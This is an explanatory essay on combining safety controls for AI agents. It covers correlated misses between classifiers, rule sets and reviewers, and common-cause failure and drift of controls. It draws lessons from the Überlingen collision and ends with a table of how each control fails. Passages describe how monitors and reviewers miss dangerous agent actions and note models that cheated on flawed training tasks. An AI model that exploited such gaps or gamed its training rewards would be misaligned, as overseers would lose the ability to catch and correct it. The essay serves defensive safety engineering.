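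Two controls can miss the same harmful actions even when neither influences the other, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 80% of dangerous commands are obvious and two reviewers always catch them, but each reviewer misses a random half of the remaining 20%. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all dangerous commands. Both miss the same 5% (20% × ½ × ½), which is five times the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

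In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a control should block. One control was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns. The others were language models that read and judged each action.

| Pair of controls | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
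| Two language models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model behaved almost like independent controls, but a second model added much less than its accuracy would suggest. Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap in the models' errors came from actions that are hard for any reviewer and how much from similarities between the models. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

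A control's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor predictor of how much it adds to other controls. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns alone missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet it caught two or three that such a group had missed.

These results are for test cases that nobody adapted to evade the controls, and developers had used many of the cases to improve the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from an unfamiliar domain, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

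### Adding a person to a classifier

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers and auto mode's classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic didn't publish a combined miss rate, but one can be calculated from its counts:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

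The classifier alone missed 116 commands (11.0%). If a refusal from either the classifier or the tester had been enough to stop a command, 110 would still have passed (10.4%). About 100 would have passed if the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's. The number is higher because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

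Adding a reviewer who approves by reflex therefore achieves very little. The experiment doesn't show how much an attentive reviewer would add, but one who caught 80% of the commands the classifier missed would cut the number getting through from 116 to 23.

A reviewer who sees only the requests the classifier lets through would find it harder to stay attentive, though. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier stops 89% of the dangerous ones, only about one in 9,000 of the requests that reach the reviewer is dangerous.

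An attentive person may catch different errors than a model would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that people and AI models learn from different data in different ways. Small changes to an image that reliably fool image classifiers affect people only under severe time limits, and then much less. But people make correlated mistakes too. The same paper cites a well-known experiment in which teams of programmers worked separately but wrote programs with coinciding errors.

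The way an organisation combines two verdicts can matter more than the accuracy of either. The classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) if either could block a command alone, but only 137 (13.0%) if the tester could overrule the classifier, so that a block needed both. The second figure may be too low, because the testers never saw the classifier's verdict and a warning might have made them more careful.

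### How controls weaken one another

A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several controls at once. Suppose three controls each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But if 10% of each control's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator password, they fail together about once in a thousand times. A fourth control would hardly help if it depended on the same password, but it might help a great deal if it had a separate login.

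Controls can also fail together because they share a mistaken idea of what counts as harm. If a company uses one list of dangerous actions to write its rules, instruct its classifier and train its staff, all three will probably miss whatever the list omits.

People may also take less care because another control exists. Uber, for example, switched off its test car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the operator. In the worst case, adding a control increases the total risk. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone misses 20% of dangerous actions. The company installs a filter that stops half of them, but the reviewer trusts the filter and now misses 60% of the rest, so together they miss 30%, more than the reviewer missed alone.

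After the break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It has since added several more layers.

An automated warning doesn't help if the person reviewing it wrongly dismisses it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that this had happened in its own training process. Its models learn by practising on tasks, and a badly designed task can reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspect tasks, and a person judged each flag. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

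The reviewers were under pressure because, by the spring, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, for problems ranging from cheating to faulty configuration. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise. Both are needed, because reviewers who see many false alarms have good reason to expect the next flag to be false too.

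When a monitor can act only with a person's agreement, their success rates multiply instead of their miss rates. If the monitor flags 90% of flawed tasks and the reviewer upholds 70% of those flags, together they remove only 63% of the flawed tasks. The monitor alone would remove 90%, but it would also remove more good tasks.

### Delay and drift inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods from established safety engineering to look for problems of this kind in an imaginary company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. They based the company on regulations, research and AI developers' public documents, and assumed that it already had sandboxes, monitoring and human code review.

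Every control may work as designed and still act too late to prevent harm. The documents mention monitoring that runs up to half an hour behind the agent, and the monitor's risk score may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the agent's code. An order to shut down the agent can also come too late, either because the warning sits in a queue or because the company's decision procedure takes too long.

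Controls can also weaken gradually. The same company policies determine what the agent may do, how closely people review its code and which events trigger an alert. Over months, staff add exceptions to the permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The amount of code grows, but the number of reviewers doesn't. Each change may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster and all loosen control. As a result, controls that once backed each other up can end up missing the same things.

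A new model can suddenly create such a gap if the monitors are still fitted to the old one. A change of model can also easily go unnoticed. In Yang's tests, the provider of one language model silently substituted an older version in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of them the only trace was one field in the log.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents name someone who can widen an AI system's deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it. The documents don't name anyone responsible for keeping the rules behind the permissions and sandboxes up to date, either. A company with such a gap could loosen its controls quickly but struggle to tighten them.

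The analysis shows how controls could weaken, but Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that any company's controls have weakened. Companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly. The method for studying drift also assumes that nobody is trying to evade the controls, but an AI agent might. To find out whether drift is happening, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies track the number and age of exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Outside auditors could see the full figures, and the public could see a summary.

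### When people decide with AI advice

In many combined systems, a person receives an AI's advice and then makes the decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 standard deviations.

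The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

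Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. People who are bad at it can't tell the AI's good advice from bad, so their changes make the result worse.

Later evidence is mixed but mostly points the same way. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 in this collection showed no overall gain or loss, which might have meant combinations were improving. But in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, examined 420 newer papers on generative AI and found an average loss of 0.35 against the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 results they collected allowed this comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

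In the newer collection, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies from the 2024 paper and found that the AI's explanations were associated with better results when people also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the studies could explain them.

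Medicine may not be an exception, although most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from combining people and AI. The studies defined success inconsistently, and a team can do better than an unaided doctor but worse than the AI alone.

These experiments are evidence against giving a person the final decision merely because they are a person, but they are weaker evidence against using a person as an extra safeguard. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 collection, the person could replace the AI's answer with a worse one, whereas a reviewer who can only block an agent's actions can't turn a refusal into an approval. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, while a safeguard may be worth having because it prevents one disaster.

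### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their systems coordinate, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend.

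BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence:

| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 seconds | An alarm warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich but can't get through |
| 50 seconds | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev has just started down |
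| 29 seconds | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. A copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller didn't know about the TCAS command, because the system had no automatic link to the ground.

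Several other safeguards had already failed, some from a common cause. Technicians were working on the Zurich centre's systems that night, and their work cut the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres for more than eleven minutes. The backup phone system also had a fault. The work also removed the visual warning of an approaching conflict from the controller's screen, and the controller didn't know it was gone. A separate audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

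The controller was also alone, covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Managers had tolerated this arrangement at quiet times for years. It left no second person who might have noticed the conflict, on a night when the equipment was less able to compensate.

The crews had no consistent rule to follow either. ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, pointed out in a letter to governments after the collision that it had already told pilots in its 1997 training guidance to follow TCAS over a controller. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes.

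The two aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The altitudes suggest that a consistent rule to follow either one might have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed near 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

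### The rule that followed

ICAO strengthened its procedures in 2003. The UK version, in the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller resumes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart only after acknowledging that the crew has returned, or is returning, to its assigned route.

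ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for following TCAS over the controller. The controller may not know which instructions the pilots have received from TCAS, and the instructions to the two aircraft work only as a pair. BFU added that checking with the controller could use up the time left to avoid the collision.

The rule gives TCAS priority only briefly and for a narrow purpose. Pilots may disobey TCAS if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, a dangerous change of wind or nearby ground also take priority over TCAS (ICAO, 2003), because a crew that avoids another aircraft could still hit the ground.

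Two near misses show the effects of following the rule and of breaking it. EUROCONTROL (2007), which coordinates air traffic in Europe, describes a Boeing 737 whose pilots followed a TCAS instruction to descend although a controller had ordered them to climb. The other crew also followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. The aviation journalist Learmount reports another case, in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 obeyed the controller and climbed while the other aircraft climbed on a TCAS instruction, and the two missed each other by 400 feet.

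### Whether the mechanism or the person should prevail

The strongest argument for letting a mechanism prevail is lack of time. The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute to settle a disagreement between two authorities while also flying the aircraft. This argument doesn't apply when a decision can wait, because a person can then find out what triggered the mechanism. Most disagreements about deleting a database can wait, as long as the system holds the command in the meantime.

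Which control should prevail also depends on the quality of each side's information. TCAS tracked the other aircraft directly, while the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was on their left. The F-16's ground-collision system has reliable data, whereas MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, relied on one faulty sensor and overpowered the pilots. A mechanism should therefore prevail only while it can check that its measurements are sound. For a software agent, a program can usually work out which files a command will delete better than a person can, but a person may know better whether anyone still needs them.

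There is more reason to let a person overrule a mechanism in new situations, because designers can give the mechanism good instructions only for cases they have analysed. In 2001, two airliners over Japan came within about 10 metres of each other after one crew ignored its collision-avoidance system, TCAS. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots could see each other, and one crew reversed its manoeuvre while the other steepened its descent. Their judgement prevented a collision that TCAS could no longer prevent. But the crews might not have needed to improvise if both had obeyed TCAS, and ICAO warns that what pilots see can mislead them, especially at night. Before the Überlingen collision, for example, the Tupolev's navigator thought the other aircraft would pass beneath them.

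If an action can't be undone, there is a good case for letting whichever side objects prevail, even if that side is usually wrong. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in Anthropic's March tests. Suppose also that a person approves 97% of harmless actions and the same share of dangerous ones as the testers did. An action that the classifier blocks and the person would approve is then dangerous about one time in six. The person is usually right, but should still give way if a dangerous action would do more than about five times as much damage as a needless block.

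This argument holds only if blocking is safe, and it may not be if the agent is halfway through moving records between databases. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) recommend that actions with graver consequences require stronger authorisation, from checks that share fewer weaknesses. They add that the harm from delay also counts.

A rule can also let the mechanism prevail by default but give the person a deliberate way to override it. Claude Code's auto mode never approves sending secrets to an outsider, but users can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The extra step stops someone from overriding the block with a reflexive click, but it doesn't stop someone whom an attacker has deceived. An organisation may therefore want a second person to approve any override of a block on an irreversible action.

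Everyone has to know in advance whether the human or the automated control prevails, and each needs information about what the other has done. BFU recommended that TCAS automatically report its instructions to controllers. Similarly, an agent's operator needs to know at once when an automated control has blocked or reversed an action. Otherwise, the operator may give an order that undoes the block or reversal.

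### The controls compared

A backup is most useful when it keeps working despite the fault that defeats the main control. A fixed rule is therefore a better backup for an automated reviewer than a second language model, even if the model is more accurate, because the model is more likely to share the reviewer's faults.

| Control | What it needs | How it typically fails | How the failure shows itself | What can back it up |
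|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed constraint | A rule that describes the harm, covers every route to it and allows no more than the task requires | The agent does harm through a permitted action or an unguarded route | The logs show only permitted actions, so the damage may be the first sign | A sandbox; a reviewer that considers an action's effects |
| Sandbox | A correctly configured boundary with no flaw the agent can find | Someone leaves a connection open, or the agent breaks into a service it can reach | Unexpected network traffic, or a complaint from outside | A check before each run; a live monitor that can end the run |
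| Formal verification | A specification that captures the harm, a model that matches reality, and sound tools | The harm lies outside what the proof covers | A deliberately broken version still passes, or the real system behaves unlike the model | Tests of the real system; a run-time safety controller |
| Run-time safety controller | Accurate measurements, time and power to recover, and a safe fallback | A sensor fails, or the system behaves differently from the prediction | Interventions that come too late or for no reason | Independent sensors; an operator who can interrupt it |
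| Human approval | A reviewer who sees the consequences, understands them, and has time and freedom to refuse | The reviewer approves by habit or trusts a misleading description | Very quick approvals, including of planted dangerous requests | An automated reviewer; a delay during which people can undo the action |
| Automated reviewer | Information that reveals the harm, and a request that deserves trust | It can't see an action's effects, or misreads what the user allowed | Planted tests get through, or damage follows an action it approved | Fixed rules for actions that must never run; a specialist for high-stakes changes |
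| Human monitoring | Enough time to notice, understand and act | The person looks away, loses track or reacts too late | Slow or missing responses in drills and near misses | Alarms; automatic limits that act without the person |
| Shutdown | A timely decision, authority, a command that reaches every copy, a system that doesn't prevent the stop, and a safe stopped state | People hesitate, a copy keeps running, or stopping does harm itself | Activity continues after the command, or other services break | Access keys that expire; a separate program that finishes or reverses unfinished work |
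| Backups and undo periods | A copy the agent can't reach, and someone who notices the loss in time | The same action destroys the copy, or the harm is a leak that nobody can reverse | A practice recovery fails | A second copy under a different account; a control that blocks the action beforehand |
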